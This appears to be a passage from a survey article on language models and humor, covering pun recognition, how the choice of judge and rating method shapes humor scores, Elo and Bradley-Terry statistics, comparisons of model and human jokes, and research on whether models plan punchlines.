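| GPT-5.1 | Is it a pun? | 93% | 38% |
| | Is it a pun, and how does it work? | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Is it a pun? | 98% | 27% |
| | Is it a pun, and how does it work? | 97% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Is it a pun? | 97% | 13% |
| | Is it a pun, and how does it work? | 97% | 35% |

When the researchers asked only whether a text was a pun, all three models called most of the non-puns puns. All three rejected far more non-puns when they also had to explain each pun by naming its two words and their two meanings. GPT-5.1 also rejected more real puns, so it had partly just become stricter. But the average of its accuracy on puns and its accuracy on non-puns rose from 66% to 85%, which strictness alone would not produce. GPT-5.1 could tell most of the non-puns from puns, but did not do so when asked only for a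 yes-or-no answer.

The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.1 rejected 58% of the non-puns, up from 38%, when asked whether the picture was *not* a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that post-training makes models too ready to agree with the person asking. People seem to make the opposite mistake. *Words at Play* (2026), a study of spoken puns, found that listeners tended to miss puns rather than imagine them. The three models in the table date from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

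These results also limit what can be concluded from the high scores that Narad and colleagues reported. They asked for explanations only of real jokes, so a model that can explain any joke would do just as well on their test even if it also explained sentences that aren't jokes.

### What this implies about writing jokes

A high score may not settle whether a model understands jokes. In Neuroscience News' *Can Robots Crack a Joke?*, Hessel says one can reasonably argue that no machine can truly understand, because understanding is a human thing, but he finds the models' performance impressive either way. It is more useful to ask which of the four abilities a joke writer needs.

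Explaining a joke starts from the finished text. Someone explaining the dogma riddle only has to see why the word "dogma" fits, whereas the writer has to find it among all the words that begin with the name of an animal, most of which don't produce a joke. Many people who understand the kosher joke could not have written it, so a model that explains jokes well may still write poor ones.

Recognizing jokes helps a model write them mainly by letting it discard failed drafts. A model that accepts "brag gone" as a pun will also accept its own near misses. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that making the model name both words and both meanings before it keeps a draft would be a simple remedy.

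Models are less reliable at ranking the drafts that do work, which matters for choosing among them. In an example from *Anamnesis* (2026), the caption "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today" beat one about a house that "comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center". Both are clearly jokes about selling a house in a bad spot, but understanding them is not enough to predict which one readers will like more.

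Training a model to choose captions may also help it write them. Vural and colleagues show three captions written by a model they had trained only to choose, including "Sorry, I can't grant wishes—just unclog drains" for a fairy with a plunger, but three examples without scores are weak evidence. A model that, like o3, is good at matching captions to cartoons and explaining them but much worse at ranking them would write captions that fit the cartoon and make sense but often aren't funny. Its weak jokes would be evidence of poor judgment about what people like, but little evidence of whether it understands jokes.

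## Measuring how funny a joke is

Whether a joke is funny depends on who judges it. A single reader, a crowd of voters, a magazine editor and a professional comedian often choose different jokes, so the choice of judge can determine which writer looks better.

One reader's reaction depends on taste and mood. Averaging a crowd's ratings evens out such differences but tends to favor jokes that most people get at once. An editor chooses jokes for a particular publication. A comedian has heard far more jokes than most people, so a premise that seems new to an audience may seem stale to the comedian.

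### How the choice of judge reverses a result

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compiled captions from 227 *New Yorker* contests. For nearly every contest they kept the three finalists the editors chose and the 20 captions the crowd rated highest among the rest. A writer who produced only captions like those 20 would do very well in a public vote but never reach the final. By contrast, the professional in Vural and colleagues' test agreed with the editors every time but not with the crowd's close decisions.

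Some judges also respond to things the text leaves out. Spangher and colleagues compared 36 *Saturday Night Live* sketches that aired with 36 that the show cut after dress rehearsal, and their models could not tell from the scripts which had aired. They attribute this to performance and timing, although 72 scripts are too few to reveal a weak difference.

A score that works for one kind of joke can fail on another. In *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), researchers trained a small model on people's ratings of cartoon captions, and it learned to rank captions from contests it had not seen. But when it ranked replies from conversations, its rankings correlated negatively with those of a second model, which predicts whether an audience will laugh. One of the researchers compared replies and mostly preferred those the second model ranked higher, but one person's judgments are weak evidence.

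The wording of the question also matters. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a punchline. Japanese speakers rated answers to 200 prompts from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including "empathy", meaning how relatable the answer is.

| Answer | Novelty | Empathy | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
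| Human answer with the most votes | 2.63 | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| Human answer with an average number of votes | 2.32 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Human answer with the fewest votes | 2.14 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Top human answer to a different prompt | 2.38 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.28 | 2.05 | 1.80 |

In Sakabe and colleagues' comparison, answers to the wrong prompt ranked second on novelty, ahead of Gemini's answers and the average human answer. They ranked last on funniness, below even the serious answers that the researchers had GPT-4.1 write.

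Voters can also influence one another. One of the two websites that supplied the human answers shows each answer's vote count during voting, which helps early and popular answers. The other hides the counts until voting ends.

### Rating scales and pairwise comparison

The simplest method is to have people rate each joke on a scale and average the ratings. But people use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 5. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge only picks the funnier of two jokes.

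Average ratings and pairwise votes can produce different winners. Suppose five people give joke A ratings of 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, and all of them give joke B a 3. A has the higher average, 3.2 against 3.0, but B wins the pairwise vote by three to two. The pairwise vote doesn't measure how much two people loved A, or whether either joke is any good, since a bad joke can beat a worse one.

Rating scales work especially badly when the judge is a language model. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B score jokes about news headlines from 0 to 100. The 15 jokes about one headline, on experts weighing in on body wipes, got only six different scores. A rambling 163-word monologue got 87, while a shorter joke asking if the experts weigh in by standing on a scale got 62, which Ajayi and Mitra thought was too low. They then tried separate marks for four qualities, but 88.5% of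 jokes got the same total. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. They switched to comparing jokes in pairs instead.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise comparisons produce a long list of wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model turns this list into one rating per system. It assumes that each system *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and that

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

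Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess, with *R* = 400 log₁₀ π. The formula then becomes

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400))

If system *i* is 40 points ahead, the exponent is −40/400 = −0.1. Since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.794, the probability is 1/1.794, or about 56%.

| Gap in points | Expected wins for the higher-rated system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
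| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

To fit the model, software searches for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. These ratings let us rank systems that were never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that funniness can be measured on a single scale, but differences in taste can break this assumption. If a third of voters rank three systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. The model gives all three the same rating. Ajayi and Mitra looked for such cycles among nine systems and found none, but their judges were language models, whose tastes may vary less than people's.

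Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from different leaderboards are not comparable. Ajayi and Mitra set the average rating to 1000, and GPT-5 got 1308 in a tournament of nine systems. In *HumorGen* (2026), another paper by the same two researchers, GPT-5 got 1379 from the same judge on headlines from the same test. That tournament had 15 systems, and GPT-5 probably got a higher rating because more of them were weak, which lowered the average strength of the systems.

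### Confidence intervals and tied ranks

A different set of votes would have given slightly different ratings. Researchers estimate this variation by bootstrapping. They draw votes at random from the recorded ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fit the ratings again. Ajayi and Mitra did this 200 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

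Detecting a small difference between two systems takes many votes. After 100 votes, the margin of error on the winning percentage is about 10 percentage points either way, so a 56% score could easily be luck. It takes about 300 votes to bring the margin below 6 percentage points, which is just enough to detect a 40-point rating gap.

Leaderboards often give systems the same rank when the votes show no significant difference between them. MWAHAHA Competition's *Results*, from a contest between joke-writing programs, explain that two systems that each tie with a third do not necessarily tie with each other. Suppose that A, B and C have ratings of 1040, 1020 and 1000, and that only gaps above 30 points are statistically significant. Then A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A is rated significantly higher than C.

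A confidence interval accounts for chance in which votes were collected, but not for the choice of judge. Ajayi and Mitra had a second model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, judge the same jokes. On one of their two tests, the interval for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 1043 to 1069 with Llama as the judge and 1089 to 1114 with Qwen, so the two intervals don't overlap.

### How far people agree

The largest set of repeated human ratings discussed here comes from HaHackathon, a competition that Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*. They collected 10,000 short texts, mostly tweets, and had 20 Americans judge each one, five from each of four age groups. The judges said whether the text was meant to be humorous and, if so, rated how funny it was from 1 to 5.

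Meaney and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.736 for whether a text was meant as humor and 0.124 for how funny it was. The 0.736 may be a little high, because the organizers replaced judges who failed to recognize enough of the obvious jokes. The 0.124 means that one person's rating of how funny a text is predicts another's poorly.

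The average of many people's ratings is much more stable than one person's rating. By the standard formula for combining raters, a reliability of 0.124 for one person rises to roughly 0.74 for the average of 20. A researcher can therefore measure quite well how funny a crowd finds a joke and still have little idea whether a particular reader will laugh.

The competing systems were fine-tuned language models much smaller than today's. The best one recognized humor with an F1 score of 0.985. Meaney and colleagues also asked teams to predict which jokes were controversial, meaning that their ratings varied more than usual, and the systems had learned almost nothing about this. The best F1 was 0.630, while a program that called every joke controversial would have scored 0.624. Five of the top ten teams got exactly that program's F1 and accuracy. The winner's accuracy was 49%, but answering "not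 controversial" every time would have been right 55% of the time.

### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. In Ajayi and Mitra's main tournament, the judge compares two jokes about the same prompt, picks a winner and labels what worked and what failed, using categories based on the General Theory of Verbal Humor. Llama and Qwen each judged all 25,200 pairs.

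The two judges' rankings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.889. This is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and the judges ordered 34 the same way and 2 differently, giving (34 − 2)/36 = 0.889. On individual pairs of jokes, they agreed 83% of the time.

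The agreement between the two judges doesn't show that people would agree with either of them. Two judges that both preferred longer jokes would tend to agree with each other even if people disagreed with both. Models learn from much the same text, so they may well share such preferences. Ajayi and Mitra also rejected other judges for unstable or biased results before choosing these two, which may have raised the agreement.

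Three people judged 90 pairs of jokes. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.416 among the three people and 0.505 between the two models. It ranged from 0.434 to 0.458 between Llama and each person, and from 0.334 to 0.446 between one person and another. On these pairs, Llama agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But 90 pairs and three people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They are also too few to test the leaderboard, because there are only 2.5 pairs of jokes on average for each pair of systems.

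Ajayi and Mitra compared one rater with another, which avoids the common mistake of comparing a rater with a single label pooled from several people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that where people disagreed, comparing with a pooled label often made LLM judges of text about software seem to match or beat humans.

Some models also seem to favor their own jokes. In a pilot with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one, and each ranked itself first. This looks like favoritism in Gemini's case, because its jokes won only 63% of their comparisons when Llama was the judge. The evidence that GPT-5 favors its own jokes is weak, because they won 84% with Llama as the judge.

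Model ratings may also depend on different qualities than human ratings do. Sakabe and colleagues found that people's funniness ratings depended most on empathy, while models' ratings depended most on novelty. A model used as a judge could therefore overrate answers that are merely strange.

Written criteria can capture much of what a crowd likes. Spangher and colleagues trained two models to predict which Reddit jokes got the most upvotes, one using the jokes' text and the other using their scores on written criteria such as misdirection. The criteria model achieved about 85% of the text model's improvement over chance. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humor to be among the hardest things to put into words. But the text model may itself capture much less than what readers respond to. The study also excluded jokes shorter than 200 characters, which made up 87% of the total.

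### Cards Against Humanity

The widest gap between models and people is in *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card in their hand. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used 4,947 rounds from the game's website, each recording one player's choice from ten cards. Five models played every round twice, with the cards in a different order the second time: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.

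The models picked the player's card 13% to 18% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Two models picked the same card 21% to 45% of the time, depending on the pair. The models also had preferences unrelated to the joke. DeepSeek favored the third card in the list and Grok the last. All five models except GPT-5.2 chose cards about bodies and bodily functions much more often than people did. A simple formula using only a card's topic and position, not the sentence it completed, predicted 36% of Grok's choices.

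The low match with people is partly due to the data. Each round records only one player's choice, so nobody knows how often a second player would pick the same card, and even an excellent judge of humor might not match the first player often. But the models did worse than a program that always chose the card with the best record among other players, again ignoring the sentence. That program matched the player 19% of the time. It had learned from 84,110 earlier rounds, while the models had no information about these players. The models also had to answer with only a card, and might have done better if they could write out their reasoning first.

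### Selected human jokes and raw model jokes

Published human jokes have usually been chosen from a larger set. A test that compares the three finalists in *The New Yorker*'s caption contest with the first caption a model writes therefore measures the effect of that selection as well as the quality of the writing.

Submitting only the best of several jokes can have a very large effect on ratings. Suppose a person and a model write equally well and judges can always tell which joke is better. The person writes ten jokes and submits the best, while the model submits its only joke. Each of the 11 jokes is equally likely to be the best, so the person wins 10 times out of 11, which is a 400-point lead on the Elo scale. A user who generates ten jokes and posts the best one gives the model the same advantage.

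Sakabe and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with human answers that had received many, average or few votes. Gemini's answers were funnier than the least popular human answers but less funny than the average ones, so a test with only one of these groups could have made Gemini look good or bad, depending on the group.

### Learning the punctuation

A classifier can also separate good jokes from bad ones using cues unrelated to humor. Spangher and colleagues trained one to tell *New Yorker* finalists from other entries, with an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random finalist above a random non-finalist, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The finalists came from the magazine's website and had curly quotation marks, while the other captions had straight ones or none. Making quotation marks and dashes uniform lowered the AUC to 0.730.

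Other clues remained, including symbols such as emoji and semicolons that appeared only in the non-finalists. Editors had also tidied the finalists' endings, so 85% of finalists ended with a period, compared with 69% of the rest, and far fewer ended with an exclamation mark. After the researchers removed these differences too, simple classifiers based on words or letters scored about 0.55 at telling finalists from the crowd's favorites, which is close to guessing. Similar clues may have helped the text-only model that Hessel and colleagues trained to pick out finalists.

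People who post popular jokes on Reddit often add a line thanking readers for an award, so a classifier could learn that thanks predict upvotes. Spangher and colleagues deleted such lines before training.

Human voters also respond to formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 pairwise votes on general answers from 116 language models, collected by a French website. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 30 Elo points, after adjusting for which models wrote the two answers. A joke test can avoid this by showing all jokes in the same plain format.

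## How language models compare with human joke writers

Researchers comparing language models' jokes with people's have reached opposite results. ChatGPT 3.5, the free version of OpenAI's chatbot in 2023, outperformed most of the people in one test, while stronger models lost to people in another. The human jokes in these tests range from answers that online workers wrote for a few cents each to the winners of contests with thousands of entries. The same model's jokes can therefore rate well or poorly depending on which human jokes they are compared with.

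### ChatGPT and ordinary people

In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, the psychologists Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) gave the same nine prompts to ChatGPT 3.5 and 105 American crowd workers. Three asked for a funny expansion of an acronym such as "C.O.W." Three had a blank to fill, such as the name of a seldom-mentioned room in the White House. The other three were "roast" prompts, which asked for an honest and funny response to something awful, such as a friend's bad singing.

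Each worker wrote one answer per prompt, and ChatGPT wrote twenty. Another 200 workers then rated answers from 0 (not funny at all) to 6 (very funny) without knowing where they came from. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63, and the human-written answers averaged 2.20.

| Task | Human writers whom ChatGPT outscored | Raters who scored ChatGPT higher |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 73% | 58% |
| Fill in the blank | 63% | 50.5% |
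| Roasts | 87% | 73% |

The raters saw a random sample of jokes from each side, so the test was fair in that respect. But the human side was weak. Both average ratings were below the middle of the scale, and the workers earned $2.58 for the whole task, or about 29 cents a joke. Gorenz and Schwarz also dropped 18 people who admitted copying their jokes. If others had used ChatGPT without saying so, the real gap was probably wider than the measured one. But the method did not include a similar check on whether ChatGPT's jokes were new.

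Gorenz and Schwarz found the roast result surprising because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to avoid offensive speech. The prompts may partly explain the result. A prompt such as "listening to that was like ____" already contains most of the joke, and the writer only has to add an exaggerated comparison.

Researchers compared ChatGPT with the professional writers of *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper. They showed ChatGPT the 50 most recent headlines from the paper's "Local" section and asked for 20 more in the same style. They chose that section because its jokes don't depend on recent news, which ChatGPT could not follow. Then 217 psychology students each rated five of ChatGPT's headlines and five from *The Onion* without knowing the source. The students found the two sets about equally funny.

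This result is more impressive than the first, because *The Onion*'s editors had already chosen which headlines to print. But ChatGPT had 50 professional examples of the form it needed, including the 20 it later competed with. The study was also small enough that it could easily have missed a gap of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation, the size it had an 80% chance of detecting.

### What working comedians thought

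Piotr Mirowski, Juliette Love and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, recruited 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. At three-hour workshops, held at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and online, the comedians tried to write material with chatbots, filled in a questionnaire about how well the chatbots supported their creativity, and discussed the experience in groups. Most thought the chatbots were poor writing aids. They called the output bland and full of stale comic types, and one compared it to cruise ship comedy from the 1950s.

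The comedians in the workshops did not rate unlabeled jokes, and there were no human jokes for comparison. Unlike the crowd workers, they were judging whether they could use the output on stage. A line that earns a 3 out of 6 in an online survey is a success by Gorenz and Schwarz's measure, but a comedian needs funnier material to get regular work. The comedians also knew that a machine had written the text, which could have made them harsher, although people who had chosen to work with AI were presumably less hostile to it than other comedians.

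The comedians partly blamed the filters and training that companies use to keep chatbots inoffensive, which they saw as a kind of censorship. Prompts sometimes add to the effect. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry for a later joke-writing contest, whose prompt tells the model to avoid targeting people or groups and to prefer self-deprecation or jokes about harmless objects. Much stand-up comedy would break that rule, so blandness in such a system is partly the developers' choice.

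### Models against the best captions

Jifan Zhang, Lalit Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, used *The New Yorker*'s caption contest to test how well models write jokes. They compared captions by models such as GPT-4 and Claude with captions that readers had submitted. The judges were crowd workers and Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of the magazine and one of the researchers. The models did worse than the top human contestants.

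A typical caption contest gets about 6,000 entries, so ten captions from the top of the list are the best one in 600. Their writers were extremely good or extremely lucky. A model that wrote as well as the average entrant would lose to them nearly every time, as would almost every entrant. Losing to these captions shows that a model does not reliably write contest-winning captions, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model compares with the thousands of people who entered and lost.

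### Oogiri, rated on several qualities

Sakabe and colleagues' comparison, presented at the AI conference AAAI 2026, is more informative because it includes good, average and bad human answers. They used the Japanese game Oogiri, where one prompt is "a taxi driver who has awakened" and one answer has the driver offer to make the traffic jam "disappear". Half of the 200 prompts were text and half were pictures. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from the first half of 2025, answered them on their default settings.

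Four native speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4. No rater saw more than one kind of answer to the same prompt, so a good human answer couldn't make the model's answer look worse by comparison.

| Answer | Clarity | Relevance | Empathy | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 3.03 | 3.05 | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 2.57 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 1.80 |
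| GPT-4.1 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 1.86 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| Human, fewest votes | 2.02 | 2.26 | 1.51 | 1.23 |

Answers from Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude were all funnier than the least popular human answers, but those from GPT-4.1 and Claude were clearly less funny than the average human ones. Gemini came within 0.11 points of the average, and with 200 prompts and scores that vary this much, that gap could easily be due to chance. The most popular human answers scored 0.76 points higher than Gemini's, more than a standard deviation.

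These top answers had an advantage. Sakabe and colleagues kept only prompts with at least ten answers on one website and at least 100 on the other, then chose the 200 whose top answers were most popular. Each top answer was therefore the best of many, on a prompt selected for having a popular answer, whereas each model answered each prompt once.

Sakabe and colleagues concluded that the models' main weakness was empathy. Their figures support this for GPT-4.1 and Claude, which matched the average human answer on relevance but trailed it on empathy by about a quarter of a point. The evidence is weaker for Gemini, which trailed the average human answer by only 0.05 on empathy and beat it on clarity and relevance. Compared with the most popular human answers, though, Gemini fell further behind on empathy than on clarity or relevance. Its answers were easy to follow and on topic, but readers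 recognized themselves in them less often than in the best human ones.

### Can people tell who wrote the joke?

*The Roast of GPT4o* (Lemmens, Genette and colleagues, 2026) compared celebrity roasts from the American television channel Comedy Central with roasts written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants rated snippets of both without knowing the source, and the ratings did not differ significantly. In a second round, participants guessed whether a person or a machine had written the snippets. Both they and software made to detect machine-written text guessed poorly, even though GPT-4o kept reusing certain phrases to sound like a comedian.

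The experiments were exploratory, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two sets of jokes are equally good. Roasts also lose a lot in text. On television, the audience sees the target react and knows the person delivering the insult. Comedians write for that setting, so showing the jokes as text in a survey probably weakens the human ones more than the machine's. Still, if readers can't tell the two apart, prejudice against AI can't have had much influence on their ratings.

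IberLEF (2026), a yearly forum for testing language software in Spanish and related languages, announced a contest called HAHA with the question "Can humans identify computer-generated humor?", but the relevant task tested programs instead of people. The programs had to decide whether a joke about a news headline came from a language model or a person, and IberLEF scored them by how well they picked out the machine's jokes. A high score might only reflect clues such as punctuation, which readers might never notice. The experiment by Lemmens and colleagues is therefore better evidence on whether people can identify machine-written jokes, although it covers only one kind of joke and one aging model.

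### A contest with no human entrants

The other large humor contest of 2026 was MWAHAHA, short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, ran it as the first of that year's tasks. To keep programs from retrieving old jokes, the rules in SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) required each text joke to contain two given words from a list of rare combinations or relate to a given news headline. Teams could enter text jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, and a separate English task asked for captions of up to 20 words on animated images. The organizers released no rated jokes, so the teams had no official examples of what the judges liked.

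In the joke-writing competition *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), 309 people registered and 37 teams entered the final phase. Volunteers on the web and paid workers from the survey company Prolific saw two jokes written under the same constraint and chose the funnier one. Many teams built elaborate systems: they generated and ranked many candidate jokes, had models take on the personas of comedians, or trained a model further. The organizers entered Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with simple prompts, and it tied for first place in every subtask.

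Most of the elaborate systems that scored higher led by less than the margin of error. One of the joint winners in English had a rating of 1041, with a 95% confidence interval of 1009 to 1064, according to *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026). If the average rating was near 1000, that system would win about 56% of votes against an average entrant.

In the English part of the earlier trial round, one entrant led the baseline by 186 points, enough to win about three votes in four. But *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) explains that the ranking counted only each participant's best-rated submission, which favors anyone who submitted several and got lucky with one. The baseline was first or tied for first in the other four trial rankings. In the final, no system was significantly better than the baseline in any subtask.

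The MWAHAHA contest can't show whether machines write jokes as well as humans do. Its organizers describe the entries as computer systems plus their own baseline, and mention no human jokes. A system that "tied for first" was level with other programs, most of which probably ran on similar models, and votes between programs don't show whether any of their jokes are good. The constraints make quality harder to judge from the outside, because a joke that must include two words that rarely appear together may be difficult for a professional too, and the contest didn't ask any professionals to write one.

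Ajayi and Mitra later ranked nine systems in a tournament that used MWAHAHA's 300 English test headlines and 400 other prompts, spread over eight kinds of input such as everyday life, quotations and abstract concepts. The wider range makes it less likely that a system did well through one trick with headlines, but this tournament also had no human contestants.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the human jokes that the researchers used, starting with the ones that had passed through the least selection.

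| Human jokes | How they were selected | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' answers | Not at all | ChatGPT 3.5 | Model ahead |
| Oogiri answers with average votes | Middle of the voting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Roughly level |
| *Onion* headlines | Editors printed them | ChatGPT 3.5 | Roughly level |
| Comedy Central roasts | Professionals performed them | GPT-4o | No significant difference |
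| Oogiri answers with most votes | Best of at least ten | Three models from 2025 | People well ahead |
| Top *New Yorker* captions | Best of thousands | GPT-4, Claude and others | People ahead |

Models beat unselected amateurs but lose to the best of a crowd, as a writer who is better than most people but not exceptional would. How selected the human competition is seems to affect the result more than the model's age does. ChatGPT 3.5, the oldest model in the table, has the best result.

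The two comparisons with professionals don't fit this pattern as well. Editors and comedians are presumably stricter than a website's voters, yet raters scored their work about the same as the models'. One possible explanation is that headlines and insults are short and formulaic, so a model that has seen many of them needs to get only one line right. The comedians in Edinburgh wanted material for a performance, which also has to suit the performer, build over several minutes and work in front of an audience. Blind ratings of single lines don't measure any of that. The students who rated the headlines as funny as *The Onion*'s and the comedians who found the output useless could both be right.

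The judges matter too, and researchers disagree about who they should be. Gorenz and Schwarz avoided experts, arguing that experts in the arts attend to structure and react less strongly than ordinary audiences do, and that comedy writers will not lose work to a machine unless audiences like its jokes. Toplyn and Amir (2026) chose experts to rate the 80 short texts in *JEST* because they thought that non-experts judge creative work unreliably and might not predict how other people would react. They hired seven people who had written jokes for American television, with more than 120 years of combined experience, and asked them to predict how funny a typical American audience would find each text, from 0 to 3.

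The seven professionals' scores for the same 80 texts averaged between 0.35 and 1.74, depending on the rater. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.24 to 0.77. Toplyn and Amir based the final ratings on three of the seven, who were more generous and spread their scores more evenly. They justified this partly by arguing that a chatbot should be a friendly audience. Using all seven would have lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the texts.

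When one expert calls some jokes weak, the judgment is hard to interpret unless the same expert has also rated human jokes of the same kind. The comedians who called chatbots bland did not rate comparable human jokes in the workshops. Mankoff compared human and machine jokes directly, but he was only one judge, and another professional might have chosen differently.

Toplyn made the jokes in JEST with Witscript, his own program, in which a language model carries out joke-writing steps that he devised. One starts from the claim that couples who laugh together are more likely to stay together, and adds that this doesn't apply if they are laughing because one of them just fell off the roof. All three of the chosen experts, who didn't know the source, gave it the top score, which the instructions define as a great joke. But Toplyn and Amir had picked the texts by hand and included no human-written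 ones, so this is evidence that a model can write a joke that professionals admire when an experienced joke writer designs the method and selects the texts.

Live audiences would avoid some of these problems. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of comedy systems that work in real time on stage, repeats a concern that crowd workers have little stake in the task and lack the context a joke needs, and it recommends testing humor in theaters. Laughter is better evidence than a survey rating. But the review also notes that improvised theater "celebrates failure", because the audience knows how hard it is to make up comedy. An audience that has come to see a robot struggle may laugh at lines it wouldn't laugh at if a person said them. A performer can also rescue a weak line with timing, so a test on stage would need the same performer to deliver both the human and the machine jokes,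 preferably without knowing which were which.

### The newest models

The newest models in these comparisons with human jokes are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. None of the comparisons includes Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Researchers have tested some later models, but not against human joke writers. For example, in a study from the same 2026 workshop as the roast experiment, Amir, Ngo and colleagues had three professional comedians rate 200 jokes from GPT-4o and 200 from GPT-5.4.

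Language models have improved enormously at other tasks, but that improvement may not extend to writing jokes. In *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, Agrawal and Mamidi tested one small part of this question, whether larger models write funnier jokes. They had five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, ranging from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, write jokes on 50 themes. An LLM judge ranked the five in exact order of size. Human raters found no significant difference overall, and preferred the largest model only on the themes where the raters agreed with one another. The LLM judge also favored longer jokes and jokes in certain positions much more than people did.

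Models from late 2026 differ from those from 2025 in more than size, so this doesn't show that the newer ones are no funnier. It does mean that a higher score on a general benchmark, or from an LLM judge, can't replace a test with human readers and human competitors. The Oogiri design is worth repeating because it would show whether newer models have passed the average human answer and how far they still are from the best human answers. The comparison with the best answers would also be fair if each model had as many attempts as all the human contestants combined and the same voters chose its best one.

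## Planning the punchline

Ratings measure how good a model's jokes are, but not how the model came up with them. One argument is that a setup comes before its punchline but has to fit it, so anyone who regularly writes good new setups must have chosen the punchline first. If that is right, a model that writes good new riddles can plan, even though it produces one token at a time.

According to *OpenMic* (2026), a paper about a system that writes stand-up comedy, many jokes have to keep two readings open until the punchline, but next-token prediction tends to favor one dominant continuation. To address this, the paper proposes a separate mechanism for planning, criticism and timing.

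Both arguments concern what happens inside a model before it writes the punchline. Researchers can now observe and alter some of this, though most of their experiments use rhymes rather than jokes.

### The words that depend on the answer

The answer to "What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?" is "dogma". Only three words in the question depend on that answer. "Dog" has to match the first letters of "dogma", and "incontrovertibly true" has to describe what "dogma" means. The other words would suit thousands of other riddles.

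To build their puns, Cocchieri and colleagues picked a short word such as "dog", found a longer word that begins with it, simplified the longer word's dictionary definition, and only then wrote the question.

A writer working from left to right could start with "dog" and no answer in mind, but would run into difficulty after "that is". If they write the first description that occurs to them, such as "afraid of thunder", they will find that no word beginning with "dog" means that. They would be unlikely to write "incontrovertibly true" about a dog unless they already had "dogma" in mind. They only have to think two words ahead, but to choose those two words they need to know the meaning of the answer, which they haven't written yet.

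### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning latently only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word, at least two tokens further on (forward planning), and to write text that leads up to the word (backward planning).

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But there is probably no backward planning, in which "Austin" would influence the words before it, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

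Finding a later word inside a model doesn't establish either kind of planning. Researchers often look for such a word with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model plans nothing. A better test is to change the representation of the later word and see whether the model's text changes with it.

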